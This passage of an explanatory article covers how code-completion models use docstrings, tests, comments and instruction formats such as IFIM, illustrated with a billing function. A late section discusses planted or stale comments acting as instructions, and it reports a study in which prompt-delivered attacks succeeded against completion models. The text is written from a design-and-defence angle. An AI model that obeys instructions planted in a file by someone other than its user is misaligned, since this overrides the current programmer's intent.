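On real code, more recent models have gained little from docstrings. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) removed the method bodies from 400 Python classes in public projects and had seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, fill them in with all, some or none of the docstrings. Full docstrings raised the average pass rate by 0.4% to 3.1% compared with none, depending on the model and the set of classes, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In 2,267 of 2,615 comparisons, the class passed the same share of its tests either way.

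The experiment's setup partly explains the result. The models still saw the names of all classes and methods, and a name such as `get_domain_for_request` already states most of the purpose. They saw nothing else from the project, and passed only about 25% to 34% of the tests. Many failures came from using attributes that didn't exist or values of the wrong type, which a description of purpose does little to prevent. Software had also generated the tests from the original code, so the tests could check details that no docstring mentioned.

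A docstring that repeats what the name conveys probably adds little. The only useful sentence in the description of `total_due` is "Cancelled orders do not count". Few docstrings contain such a sentence, so they have little effect on an average over 400 classes.

### Examples and tests

The example in the docstring above gives one input and the correct output. A test contains the same information in a form that the computer can check:

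```python
def test_total_due():
    orders = [Order(30.0, "active"),
              Order(12.0, "cancelled")]
    assert total_due(orders) == 30.0
```

A plain sum would return 42, so the test rules out the suggestion the programmer doesn't want. But the test doesn't state the rule, and many other rules fit the same numbers. A function that returned the largest amount would pass, and so would one that ignored orders under 15. Adding a second active order worth 5 would exclude both, because the correct answer would then be 35.

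Even then, the test can't distinguish `status != "cancelled"` from `status == "active"` as long as "active" and "cancelled" are the only statuses. If the company later adds "on hold", the first condition charges the customer for those orders and the second doesn't. Read literally, the docstring settles this case, because an order on hold isn't cancelled. Prose and examples can each cover some of what the other misses, because prose states a general rule loosely and an example fixes a single case exactly.

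A test also has to be in the prompt to guide the model. Programmers usually keep tests in a separate file, such as `test_billing.py`, which an editor includes only if its search finds the file or the programmer has viewed it recently. A programmer who writes the test just before the function will probably meet the second condition. An example in the docstring avoids the problem because it is in the same file as the function.

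Adding example tests to the prompt has produced larger measured gains than the Delft study found for types or comments, though the tasks differ. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) gave GPT-4 the tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with brief descriptions. GPT-4's pass@1 was 67.1% with the description alone, 78.3% with one test in the prompt and 80.9% with all of them, so most of the gain came from the first test. However, the tests came from the set used to grade the answers, so the prompt contained some or all of the cases the code had to pass.

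*Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation* (2024) examined which features of a prompt affected Copilot's success in writing whole methods. Including examples had a highly significant effect on whether the code compiled and passed its tests for problems from LeetCode, a site with programming puzzles, but no significant effect for methods from GitHub projects. Puzzles are self-contained, and an example input and output can capture most of what they require. A method in a real project often depends on other objects and files, which are hard to put into a short example.

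An example can raise the pass rate without the model working out the rule from it. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) lists three ways an example can help: it may resolve something the description left open, show the format of the input, or lead the model to recall a different familiar solution. To separate these effects, the study compares correct examples against the same inputs with no outputs and with wrong outputs. It also uses descriptions that fit two ways of ordering a list, so that only the outputs show which is wanted. Likewise, "total due" in the billing file fits two functions, and the number 30 shows which is meant. The gain on MBPP combines all three effects, so it probably overstates how much the expected outputs themselves contribute.

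### How programmers write for the model

Programmers have adapted their comments to the tool. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke and colleagues (2022) watched 20 people, including students, professors and software engineers, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes on one of four tasks. From the recordings they drew the distinction between acceleration and exploration.

Participants usually reached acceleration, the mode in which they already knew what to write, after dividing the task into small, well-understood pieces. One participant working in Haskell gave each piece a descriptive name and a type signature, and Copilot then completed the pieces well. In this mode, people accepted suggestions that finished the current line with barely a pause, but resented long ones. One rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

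When a library was unfamiliar or code behaved unexpectedly, participants explored by letting the tool propose an approach. They were more patient in this mode, reading several alternatives, checking them by running the code or consulting documentation, and often accepting a large block so they could edit it.

Participants conveyed their intent differently in the two modes. In exploration, 57.2% of prompts were comments written for Copilot. In acceleration, 13.1% were, and 71.4% were the code the participant was typing at the time. Programmers in acceleration therefore give the model few explicit statements beyond names and types, although they have a definite intent. In exploration, they state more but often know less about what the finished code should look like.

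Fifteen of the 20 participants wrote at least one comment as a prompt. If the suggestion wasn't what they wanted, they reworded the comment and added detail. Several said that most of their comments in the session were for Copilot, and that they normally add comments only after the code is finished. Many deleted these prompts afterwards. One participant said of their comment about converting a string to an array, "I would never leave this here because it's just obvious what it's doing."

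In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025) saw the same habit with Amazon's completion tool. They observed two groups of ten computer science students on Python tasks and logged the second group's edits. The students' comments to the tool used command words such as "create", "write" and "make", while their comments for human readers explained how the code worked. One student's log contained comments for small steps, such as getting the current working directory and then getting the date from a file name. The student handed in a file without these comments but kept an explanation of the whole task.

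For `total_due`, writing in commented steps might look like this:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    # keep the orders that are not cancelled
    kept = [o for o in orders if o.status != "cancelled"]
    # add up their amounts
    return sum(o.amount for o in kept)
```

The programmer types a comment, accepts the line suggested below it, and moves on to the next. This avoids the difficulty Codex had with chained operations, since each suggestion covers one operation and the programmer can correct it before the next one builds on it. A programmer who can already divide the task this finely may find it as quick to type the code.

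Both studies are small, and Barke and colleagues observed a 2022 version of Copilot. The studies' percentages may not hold for current editors, which offer a separate prompt box. Even so, deleting prompts has a lasting effect on what public code contains.

### Why a comment is a weak instruction to a base model

Suppose the programmer addresses the model directly in the billing file:

```python
# Write a function that adds up the orders but leaves out the cancelled ones
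```

A base model only continues text. After a comment describing a function, the likely continuations include the function itself, another comment with a further requirement (as in a list of exercises), and an empty function for someone to fill in later.

Most comments in public code describe the code beside them, so the training data contain few that work as requests. If programmers generally behave like the participants in these studies, they delete their requests before sharing the file, and the pairs of request and resulting code that would teach a base model to follow requests never reach the repositories. The descriptions that remain vary in quality. Chen and colleagues noted that developers tend to spend less time on docstrings than on code, and their docstring-writing model had learned to produce lines such as "I just found this function online."

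How much a model benefits from comments depends on whether it was trained on commented code. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) trained models to repair faulty code, with or without comments in the training examples. A DeepSeek-Coder model trained without comments reproduced the programmers' fix exactly in 5.6% of cases when the faulty code had no comments and 7.9% when it did. After training with comments, its scores were 5.1% and 12.8%, respectively. Completion is a different task, but it also depends on the model having learned how comments relate to code.

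Phrasing a description as a request seems to contribute little on its own. *Less is More* (2024), a study of shortening docstrings, removed "Write a python function to" from the start of the MBPP descriptions, leaving the rest of each description in place, and pass@1 improved modestly. In the billing file, the useful words of the request are likewise "leaves out the cancelled ones". A base model can use them just as well in a docstring, because its training data contains many docstrings followed by matching code. "Cancelled orders do not count" is therefore a better prompt for such a model than "please leave out cancelled orders", and the programmer doesn't have to delete it afterwards.

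## Direct instructions to completion models

Most completion tools still use models without instruction tuning, because the tuning makes models worse at filling gaps. These base models don't follow requests, so the obvious way to let programmers give direct instructions would be to have an instruction-tuned model write the ghost text.

### Why instruction tuning harms infilling

Suppose the cursor is on the empty line below `def total_due(orders):`, with `send_invoice` further down, and the editor sends the gap to an instruction-tuned model. The model may well return this:

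```python
def total_due(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")

def send_invoice(customer):
```

The condition is right, but the editor inserts the text at the cursor. The file then contains the first line of `total_due` twice in a row and, further down, the first line of `send_invoice` twice, and Python stops with an error.

The form of the training examples probably explains much of this. A model tuned on requests and complete responses gets little practice at stopping where existing code resumes. Chat models also receive input in a template that marks conversation turns. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that this template conflicts with the markers for prefix, suffix and middle, so tool makers usually describe the gap in words instead. Further training can also overwrite skills a model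 learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same open models, using the infilling markers for both. The table gives the scores for the Qwen2.5-Coder family in percent, with the base model's before the arrow and the tuned model's after it. The first three tests have code on both sides of the gap. In the last, the model writes a whole method of a class from a description.

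| Parameters | One line of a short function | Blocks, conditions and library calls | One line of a class | Whole method from a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| 7 billion | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

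In models with 7 billion parameters or more, tuning lowered every infilling score and raised every score for writing from a description. The last two columns use the same set of classes, so the type of task must account for the difference. Tuning makes a model better at turning a docstring into a method but worse at fitting a line between existing lines.

The size of the loss varies widely. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model fell from 64.3% to 11.0% on blocks, conditions and library calls, but scored about the same as before on single lines of short functions. The smallest Qwen model improved by 18 points on those single lines. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the problems, but they can't check because its training data isn't public.

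They also tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and saved 12 intermediate versions. As tuning went on, instruction following improved, while infilling generally declined, with some fluctuation. Completion from descriptions also improved, but by less in the later stages.

Instruction tuning seems to suppress the infilling skill more than erase it. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, further training on infilling examples raised the instruction-tuned model from 23.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the base model with the same further training (63.1%). That would be surprising if instruction tuning had erased the skill.

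*Copilot Arena* (2025) supports this reading. It describes a VS Code extension that shows programmers suggestions from two models and lets them vote. Its developers found popular chat models "essentially unusable" for infilling in early tests, but most of the errors were bad formatting and duplicated code, and few were in logic. To fix this, they had the model start its answer by repeating the end of the prefix and finish by repeating the start of the suffix, so that software could cut the repeated parts, much as an editor would have to do with the `total_due` answer above.

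### Instruction-aware Fill-in-the-Middle

Another solution is to start from a base model and add a place for instructions to the infilling format. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* calls this method Instruction-aware Fill-in-the-Middle, or IFIM. To the usual prefix P, suffix S and middle M, IFIM adds an instruction I, and it adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the average, over the training examples, of

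log P_θ(M | P, S, I)

For `total_due`, I could be "add up the amounts, leaving out cancelled orders", and M would be the body of the function. The prompt looks like this, with descriptions in place of the special tokens:

```
(marker: prefix)
# billing.py
def total_due(orders):
(marker: suffix)

def send_invoice(customer):
    number = count_due(customer.orders)
    total = total_due(customer.orders)
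    print(f"{number} orders, {total:.2f} to pay")
(marker: instruction)
add up the amounts, leaving out cancelled orders
(marker: middle)
```

The instruction could also go before the prefix or between the prefix and the suffix. The Qwen model did worse with the instruction before the prefix than it did without IFIM training (78.2% against 91.0% on one test). The researchers recommend the other two positions. The position shown here is slightly faster, because the server can reuse its stored results for the suffix when only the instruction changes.

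The format needs a marker that the model hasn't seen in this role. Adding a new token to the vocabulary would reset the part of the network that produces the output, and the model might lose some of what it had learned. The marker is instead an existing token that almost never occurs.

The programmer writes the instruction as a comment starting with `#!`, for example `#! leave out cancelled orders`. The editor moves the text into the instruction section of the prompt and can delete the comment once the programmer accepts the suggestion. Without such a comment, the model receives an ordinary infilling prompt.

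Training needs examples in which someone asks for a few lines of code and then gets them. The researchers had no access to such requests from a real product, so they made their own:

1. They took the code from two public collections of programming exercises and threw away the original instructions, which left 122,900 samples, 70% of them in Python.
2. In each sample they picked one to three consecutive lines at random as the middle.
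3. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, describe what those lines do in one sentence.
4. They dropped longer descriptions and any sample that matched a problem in common tests.

The models trained were DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion. The IHumanEval test has 312 gaps in short Python functions with the docstrings removed, and IRepoMasterEval has 256 gaps in real projects in six languages. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over the two models, using whichever instruction position worked better for each. The base models received the instruction as an ordinary comment at the end of the prefix.

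| Version | IHumanEval, no instruction | IHumanEval, with instruction | IRepoMasterEval, no instruction | IRepoMasterEval, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.3 | 87.8 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Instruction-tuned by its developer | 25.3 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| IFIM | 76.5 | 94.7 | 14.7 | 20.7 |

With an instruction, IFIM raised pass@1 from 87.8% to 94.7% on the short functions and from 14.7% to 20.7% on real projects. It also did not reduce performance when there was no instruction, which matters because programmers will write instructions only occasionally.

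However, a plain comment raised the base models' scores by 15.5 points on the short functions, while the instruction raised the IFIM models' scores by about 18. On real projects, both groups gained about six points. Much of IFIM's lead therefore comes from better completion in general, especially by DeepSeek-Coder, and only part from better use of the instruction.

The separate section seems necessary for the gains. When the researchers trained the same models on the same samples with the instructions written as ordinary comments, DeepSeek-Coder fell from 84.6% to 79.0% on the short functions, and Qwen from 91.0% to 88.5%. This is probably because the model then has to work out which comments are requests and which describe existing code.

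A separate test measured instruction-following more directly. GPT-4.1 rewrote the instructions to contradict the surrounding code, and two people judged whether the models' answers followed them. For example, the code around one gap implied a check that n equals 2, but the instruction specified 3. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote 2, and the IFIM version wrote 3. The base version followed 54.4% of the contradictory instructions, and the IFIM version followed 80.9%. Following such instructions could be useful in the billing file if the programmer wanted an audit total that includes cancelled orders, although the neighbouring function leaves them out.

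These results come from small models and mostly from synthetic instructions. GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for both the training data and the two main tests, though people revised those in the tests. To check against real requests, the researchers collected 100 GitHub changes in which a developer had deleted a TODO comment and written the code it called for. These cases had no tests, so an LLM compared each answer with the developer's code and scored it from 1 to 5. IFIM raised the average from 2.43 to 2.60 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 2.39 to 2.79 for Qwen. A score of 2 means mostly wrong and 3 means partly right, so even with the training the models usually failed to do what the developer had written down.

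The models also saw at most 20 lines on each side of the gap. A real editor may send hundreds of lines, and the researchers leave open whether an instruction would have as much effect in a longer prompt. Careless wording can also lower scores by more than IFIM training raises them. When the researchers deleted one random word from each instruction, both models' IFIM scores on short functions fell by about nine points, to 84.5% and 86.3%. Deleting "cancelled" or "out" from an instruction like "leave out cancelled orders" would change the request completely.

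### Correct code that ignores the instruction

A completion can pass its tests without following the programmer's instruction. If the instruction for `total_due` is "use a loop instead of `sum`", a version that uses `sum` still returns the right total. *C3-Bench* (2026) measures correctness and instruction-following separately on 2,195 Python completion tasks. In 1,286 of them, the instruction specifies how to write the code, and an LLM judge decides whether an answer that passes the tests also follows it. The judge agreed with experienced developers 98% of the time.

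OpenAI's o1 model passed the tests on 72.1% of these tasks, and on 62.9% it also followed the instruction. The 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 58.1% and 38.7%, and the instruction-tuned version only 49.8% and 28.8%. The tuned version may have scored lower because it is poor at infilling. An answer that doesn't fit the surrounding code fails the tests, so it can't count as following the instruction. After training on 200,000 synthetic pairs of instructions and completions, the same model reached 62.0% and 52.5%.

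When the researchers removed the instructions, pass@1 barely changed. In IFIM's tests, by contrast, the instruction described what the missing code should do, so following it made the code correct more often. A model can therefore have a high pass@1 even if it often fails to follow instructions about how to write the code.

The remaining 909 tasks specify the size of the completion, such as a certain number of lines or a single `if` block. The base Qwen model followed 5.2% of these instructions, o1 followed 59.6%, and the specially trained Qwen model followed 80.7%. Size matters to programmers who know what they want, since participants in the *Grounded Copilot* study resented long suggestions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably score higher. The large gain from training suggests that the earlier models did poorly more because they had little training on such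 instructions than because they were incapable of following them.

### Inline-edit prompts

Many editors handle direct instructions through a separate command rather than automatic completion. The programmer highlights some code, types a request into a small box and reviews the proposed change. In *Code Editing in Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues analysed such requests from users of their extension. The median request was 34 characters long, but a few long ones raised the mean to 139. The rule for `total_due` could be written as "Leave out the cancelled orders", which is 30 characters, slightly shorter than the median request.

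Requests often contained less than that, however. Chi and colleagues give examples such as "fix the syntax please", "create test cases" and "make this code beautiful". They conclude that the model has to infer much of the user's goal from the highlighted code, which had a median length of 138 tokens, or about 14 lines. A programmer who asks the model to "fix" `total_due` has chosen where and when to get help but hasn't mentioned cancelled orders. The model has to guess the rule from the same context a completion model would use, unless the tool asks a clarifying question.

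Unlike a pause in typing, a request shows the model that the programmer wants a change now. The figures come from users who chose to install a research tool and knew they were comparing models, so other programmers may write requests differently.

### Search-and-replace infilling

Zhang and colleagues tried to make chat models good at completion by changing the form of the answer. In their method, search-and-replace infilling, the prompt marks the gap with a comment and lets the model change about ten lines around it. The model first copies the lines it intends to change and then writes their replacement. Suppose the programmer has mistyped the parameter in the first line as `order`:

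```
SEARCH
def total_due(order):
    (comment marking the gap)
REPLACE
def total_due(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")
```

The answer fills the gap and corrects the typing error. Ordinary infilling can't correct the error because it only inserts text. Copying the old lines first also determines where the new ones go, so the repeated first line that broke the file in the earlier example becomes part of the replacement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to its similarity to code changes in the general training data, as with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

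Zhang and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on completing lines that depend on other files. The instruction-tuned version reproduced the original line exactly in 23.4% of cases with a written request to fill the gap, and in 44.4% with the search-and-replace format. They then trained the base model on 20,000 search-and-replace examples and 60,000 general instructions. It reached 57.6%, about the same as the original base model with ordinary infilling (57.1%). On a test that runs the code of whole projects, the trained model passed 61.6% of tasks and the base model 25.7%.

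When Zhang and colleagues planted errors in the five lines around each gap, ordinary infilling never reproduced the original code because it couldn't correct them. The trained model reproduced it in 33.0% of cases. The method took about as long as ordinary infilling, but it helped very small models less, and they haven't tried it with programmers at work. The tests show that a model with instruction training can complete code well, but they contain no requests from programmers, so they don't measure how well it would follow an instruction at the same time.

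### Comments that go to a larger model

Some products use one model for ghost text and another for requests, and let the programmer use both without leaving the file. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, does this, according to its *Code Suggestions* documentation. As the programmer types, a completion model finishes the line or a small block. When the programmer writes a comment containing certain keywords and presses Enter, GitLab sends the comment to a larger model as a request to generate code.

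| | Completion | Generation from a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | Codestral 25.08 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Usual delay | Under one second | May exceed five seconds for large blocks |
| Longest prompt taken from the current file | 32,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
| Longest answer | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

GitLab lists the default models on a separate page and may change them at any time. Splitting the work between models avoids the conflict between instruction tuning and infilling, because each model does the work it is best at. However, the wait is longer, and the programmer may not always know which model is answering. An empty function also triggers generation, so the bare line `def total_due(orders):` can go to the larger model even though the programmer has written no request. The larger model will probably write better code, but it has no information about cancelled orders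 unless the surrounding code supplies it.

The IFIM paper argues against this design for small tasks that one model could handle, because a second model adds complexity and delay, and the server can't reuse the results it has already computed for the first.

### Project instruction files

Teams can also write standing instructions for a whole project in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. A billing team could write "Cancelled orders never count towards an amount due". The file is stored with the code, so everyone on the team shares it.

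These files don't currently affect ghost text in VS Code or Cursor, two of the most popular editors. VS Code's documentation says custom instructions "don't apply to inline suggestions as you type." Cursor has a broader limit. According to its *Rules* help page, rules apply only to the agent chat, not to Tab completion or inline edits. For Visual Studio, Microsoft's separate editor, GitHub's *custom instructions support* lists Copilot's chat and code review, but not inline suggestions, as features that use instruction files.

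The documentation doesn't give a reason, but speed and training are both plausible. Cursor recommends keeping a rule file under 500 lines, and even a file within that limit could take up much of a small completion model's prompt and slow it down. A model trained mainly to fill gaps might also make little use of general rules. A programmer who relies on the project file can get the right `total_due` from an agent and the wrong one from ghost text in the same editor. To affect ghost text, the rule has to be in the code or in a file that the editor happens to include as context.

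### Instructions and in-file statements compared

A direct instruction and a docstring can contain the same words, so neither is inherently more precise, but models give the words different weight. In the IFIM tests, the same sentence led to correct code more often in the instruction section than in a comment, and it more often overrode contradictory code. A direct instruction can also be vaguer than a careful docstring because it is often short, with a median length of 34 characters.

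A statement that stays in the file is usually more worth the effort than an instruction that the editor deletes after use. The line "Cancelled orders do not count" in the docstring of `total_due` helps the model with later suggestions in the same file, such as a call to `total_due` in a new report, and it helps colleagues who read the code. A deleted instruction helps only once, and the programmer has to repeat it for `total_refunded` and every similar function. Mozannar et al. (2024), cited in the IFIM paper, found that programmers spent 11.56% of their time instructing the model and 14.05% implementing functionality themselves.

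An instruction interrupts programmers more if they have to leave the line they are working on. They can type a docstring or a `#!` comment without taking their hands off the keyboard or moving the cursor. For an inline edit, they have to select code, write a request and check the proposed change before going on. Inline edits therefore fit exploration, when programmers are already pausing to consider approaches, better than acceleration, when they want to finish a line they have in mind. Docstrings and IFIM instructions also add little delay, since they only add a few tokens to a request that the editor would send anyway, while GitLab's generation model may take several seconds to respond.

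A direct instruction is therefore most useful for requests that don't belong in the finished file, such as "Use a loop here" or "only complete this line". An exception to the pattern of the neighbouring code may also need the added emphasis of an instruction. The rule about cancelled orders is a lasting fact about the function, so it belongs in the docstring.

### Whose instructions a comment expresses

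The argument for obeying comments depends on the current programmer having written them. In a shared repository, much of the text comes from colleagues, former employees, outside contributors or copied code. Suppose a colleague added the line `#! include every order` to `billing.py` while working on an audit and forgot to delete it. A base model would treat the line as one piece of evidence among many. An IFIM model would receive it in the instruction section, which it has learned to follow even when the surrounding code conflicts with it. A programmer now writing `total_due` for customers' invoices would get a completion that includes every order, as the colleague intended for the audit.

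TODO comments are a harder case because the programmers who write them often want someone else to act on them. The IFIM paper uses them as examples of real instructions, and in many projects a programmer would be glad if the model carried out a colleague's TODO. But the colleague may have had a different function or an earlier version of the business rules in mind, and the model can't tell this from the comment.

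GitLab has changed its rules for recognising requests so that existing comments are less likely to be mistaken for them. According to an early planning note, GitLab's *Integrate Tree Sitter into IDE extensions*, the software treated a suggestion request as code generation whenever a comment of at least 10 characters stood just above the cursor, followed by a blank line or another comment. Under that rule, a comment such as `# skip cancelled orders`, whoever wrote it, became a request when a programmer placed the cursor below it and started a suggestion. The current documentation describes the trigger as pressing Enter after writing a comment with certain keywords, which ties the request more closely to the person typing.

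An editor that looks only for `#!` could mistake an ordinary line of a script for an instruction. On Unix-like systems, many scripts begin with a line such as `#!/usr/bin/env python3`, which names the program that should run the file. The IFIM paper suggests a longer marker such as `#!ai:` to avoid accidental matches, but the editor could still act on a genuine instruction that somebody else left in the file.

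A separate instruction section gives the editor a place to enforce a rule about whose words count as instructions, although it doesn't determine what that rule should be. Unlike the model, the editor can record which comments the user typed in the current session and which came with the file. It could put only the user's own recent comments into the instruction section and leave the others as ordinary context. In the example, the colleague's line would then still influence the suggestion, but less than the programmer's own request. This would be a sensible default, though it would also treat an instruction that the programmer wrote yesterday as ordinary context.

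Project instruction files raise a similar question about authority, since a whole team writes them. When rules conflict in Cursor, team rules override project rules, which override the user's own. VS Code advises programmers to remove conflicts rather than rely on any universal order. Neither policy covers ghost text, because the instruction files don't apply to it.

Safety training helps with only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested two Qwen models on a benchmark of attacks delivered through the prompt. The most direct attacks succeeded every time against the base model with ordinary infilling, and 13.8% of the time against the instruction-tuned model with search-and-replace. Safety training makes a model more likely to resist harmful requests, whoever wrote them, but "Include every order" isn't harmful in itself, so the model would have no reason to refuse it.

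## Inferring what a function is for from the code around it

Programmers often give a completion model neither an instruction nor a full description. In *ReCUBE* (2026), which tests how well models use the rest of a project, only 18% of the functions had a docstring documenting their parameters and return value. For the others, a model has to infer much of the purpose from names, neighbouring functions and calls elsewhere in the code.

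### A sum over possible intents

Because programmers with identical prompts can want different functions, the probability of a completion m in context c combines all the intents i that the programmer might have:

P(m | c) = Σᵢ P(m | i, c) × P(i | c)

P(i | c) is the probability that a programmer with this code on the screen has intent i. P(m | i, c) is the probability that a programmer with that intent would write m. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an equation of this form, with hidden "concepts" in place of intents, to explain how a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

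The billing file allows at least two intents for `total_due`. Suppose, with invented numbers, that given only the first line, 70% of programmers want to sum everything and 30% want to leave out cancelled orders. Suppose also that neighbouring functions filter out cancelled orders in 10% of the files where the programmer wants the plain sum, and in 60% of the files where the programmer wants the filter. The model then sees `count_due`, which filters out cancelled orders.

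| Intent | Probability before | Chance of such neighbours | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum everything | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Leave out cancelled orders | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.25. Given one nearby function, the intent that was initially less likely is now the more likely one.

The same update is simpler in odds, which start at 3 to 7 for leaving out cancelled orders. The neighbouring code is six times as likely under that intent, so the odds become 18 to 7. A second neighbouring function with the same filter would raise them to 108 to 7, a probability of 94%, if it were independent evidence. It usually isn't, because programmers often write a new function by copying the one above it. Calls further down the file and recent edits can also shift the odds.

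### What the likeliest completion hides

If the probability that a programmer with this file wants the filter is 0.72, an editor that always shows the filtered version gives the wrong function to 28 of every 100 such programmers. The ghost text looks the same as it would if 99 of 100 wanted the filter.

The most likely completion may not match the most likely intent. Suppose the programmer wants the plain sum with probability 0.28 and the filter with probability 0.72. Programmers who want the plain sum write it the same way 90% of the time, while those who want the filter use a condition inside `sum`, a loop, or a separate list of valid orders 30% of the time each. The plain sum then has a probability of 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.25, and each filtered version has 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.22. Choosing the most probable token at each step also produces the plain sum. It and the first filtered version both begin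 with `return sum(order.amount for order in orders`, and at that point the closing bracket is slightly more probable than the condition.

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) presents a way to show programmers where a model is uncertain about their intent. The software draws several completions from the model, treats each as something the programmer might want, and picks one to suggest. It then marks or removes the parts of that suggestion that conflict with too many of the others.

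To decide what to mark, the software estimates how useful each version of the suggestion would be. In a simplified scoring rule, a token that the programmer keeps earns 1 point and a token that the programmer deletes costs 1. For a marked token, Johnson and colleagues' example uses 0.7 and 0.3, because the programmer will check it anyway, which saves less time but makes a mistake cheaper. If p is the chance that the programmer wants the token, the average scores are

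- unmarked: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- marked: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

Marking a token is the best choice when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and below 0.3 it is better to leave the token out. With p = 0.72, the condition about cancelled orders would score 0.44 unmarked and 0.42 marked, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of weights. On three programming tasks, the full method gave a better balance of right and wrong predictions than methods that relied on the model's token probabilities. It assumes that the model's outputs vary about as much as programmers' intents do.

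### Whether models weigh intents this way

The sum describes what an ideal predictor would do. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that has learned its training distribution exactly will converge on the right concept as its prompt includes more examples, even though such a prompt looks unlike any training document. The proof covers artificial documents generated by a simple statistical process, and real code is far messier.

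Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 128 question-and-answer examples in the style of a personality it would not normally adopt, and measured how probable a matching answer became. A formula that adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the evidence from the examples predicted these probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. The probability rose slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off. Later examples counted for less than earlier ones. If code works similarly, ten filtering functions in the billing file would provide much less than ten times the evidence of one. However, the experiment used questions with fixed answer choices, not code.

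A model could also predict as if the most likely interpretation were certain, instead of averaging over all of them (a possibility raised in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, 2023). For `total_due`, the remaining 0.28 probability would then be missing from the model's own predictions as well as from the screen.

Recent models tend to repeat one interpretation. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 short Python problems, removed some requirements from each description, and turned those requirements into hidden tests. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 write five solutions to each problem, using settings that let the answers vary. Both models passed the visible tests more than 92% of the time. Of the solutions that passed, an average of 54.5% of Claude's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed a hidden test.

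For 45 of the 47 problems that Claude could be scored on, either all of these solutions met the hidden requirements or none did. The same was true for GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46 problems. Drawing five completions would therefore rarely have shown that another reading existed, which is a problem for any method that treats a model's outputs as a sample of what programmers want. The problem set is small, and one person decided what each developer had "really" wanted.

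### How much the true docstring adds

*From Context to Intent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models infer a function's unstated purpose. It used 1,211 Python functions from DevEval, a collection of open-source functions with tests. Each model received the file name, the code above the function and the function's first line, and had to write the body. In a second run, it also received the function's true docstring.

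Adding the docstring raised pass@1 from 17.51% to 32.29% for CodeLlama 7B, from 21.29% to 34.27% for a 16B DeepSeek-Coder model, and from 29.56% to 42.62% for GPT-4o. These gains suggest that the models had not already worked out the purpose from the code.

Li and colleagues illustrate the failure with a function called `serialize_data`, which turns data into text for storage or transfer. A version tag, `v1`, in the surrounding code implied that the output had to be XML, a format that older systems needed. The model wrote XML only when it had the docstring, and otherwise wrote JSON, a more common format today. In terms of the sum over intents, JSON started with much more weight than XML, and the tag did too little to change that. A programmer would also need some knowledge to infer XML, because a version tag suggests compatibility with older systems but doesn't name the format they use.

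### Inferring the purpose before writing the code

Asking a model to write a docstring before the code barely helped. Li and colleagues therefore devised a fixed series of steps, which would work like this for `total_due`:

1. Clues from names. The model interprets the file name, the function name and the parameters, and makes a first guess. `billing.py`, `total_due` and `orders` suggest an amount of money that a customer owes.
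2. Clues from the preceding code. The model summarises what the code above does, lists the important variables and helper functions, and works out what is still missing. `count_due` counts the orders that aren't cancelled, but nothing adds up their amounts yet.
3. A written docstring. The model lists the logic that the function needs, including any loops and conditions, and condenses this into a description such as "Return the amount due, leaving out cancelled orders." It then writes the body to match.

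To teach smaller models these steps, the researchers collected functions from 400 popular Python projects. Five experts wrote the reasoning and docstrings for 50 functions, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest, using a few of the experts' examples as a guide. A second model then discarded annotations that contradicted the code, leaving about 40,000 examples.

GPT-4o had access to each function's real body while it wrote the annotations, so some of the reasoning in the training data probably includes details that could not be inferred from the code above the function. A model trained on this data may learn to present guesses as deductions. If `count_due` were missing from the billing file, such a model might still write a confident docstring about cancelled orders, or about all orders.

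The table shows the results in percent. The researchers took 773 Python functions from a second benchmark, ComplexCodeEval, all in files created after 2024. This benchmark's score is higher when fewer edits would turn the model's answer into the original code.

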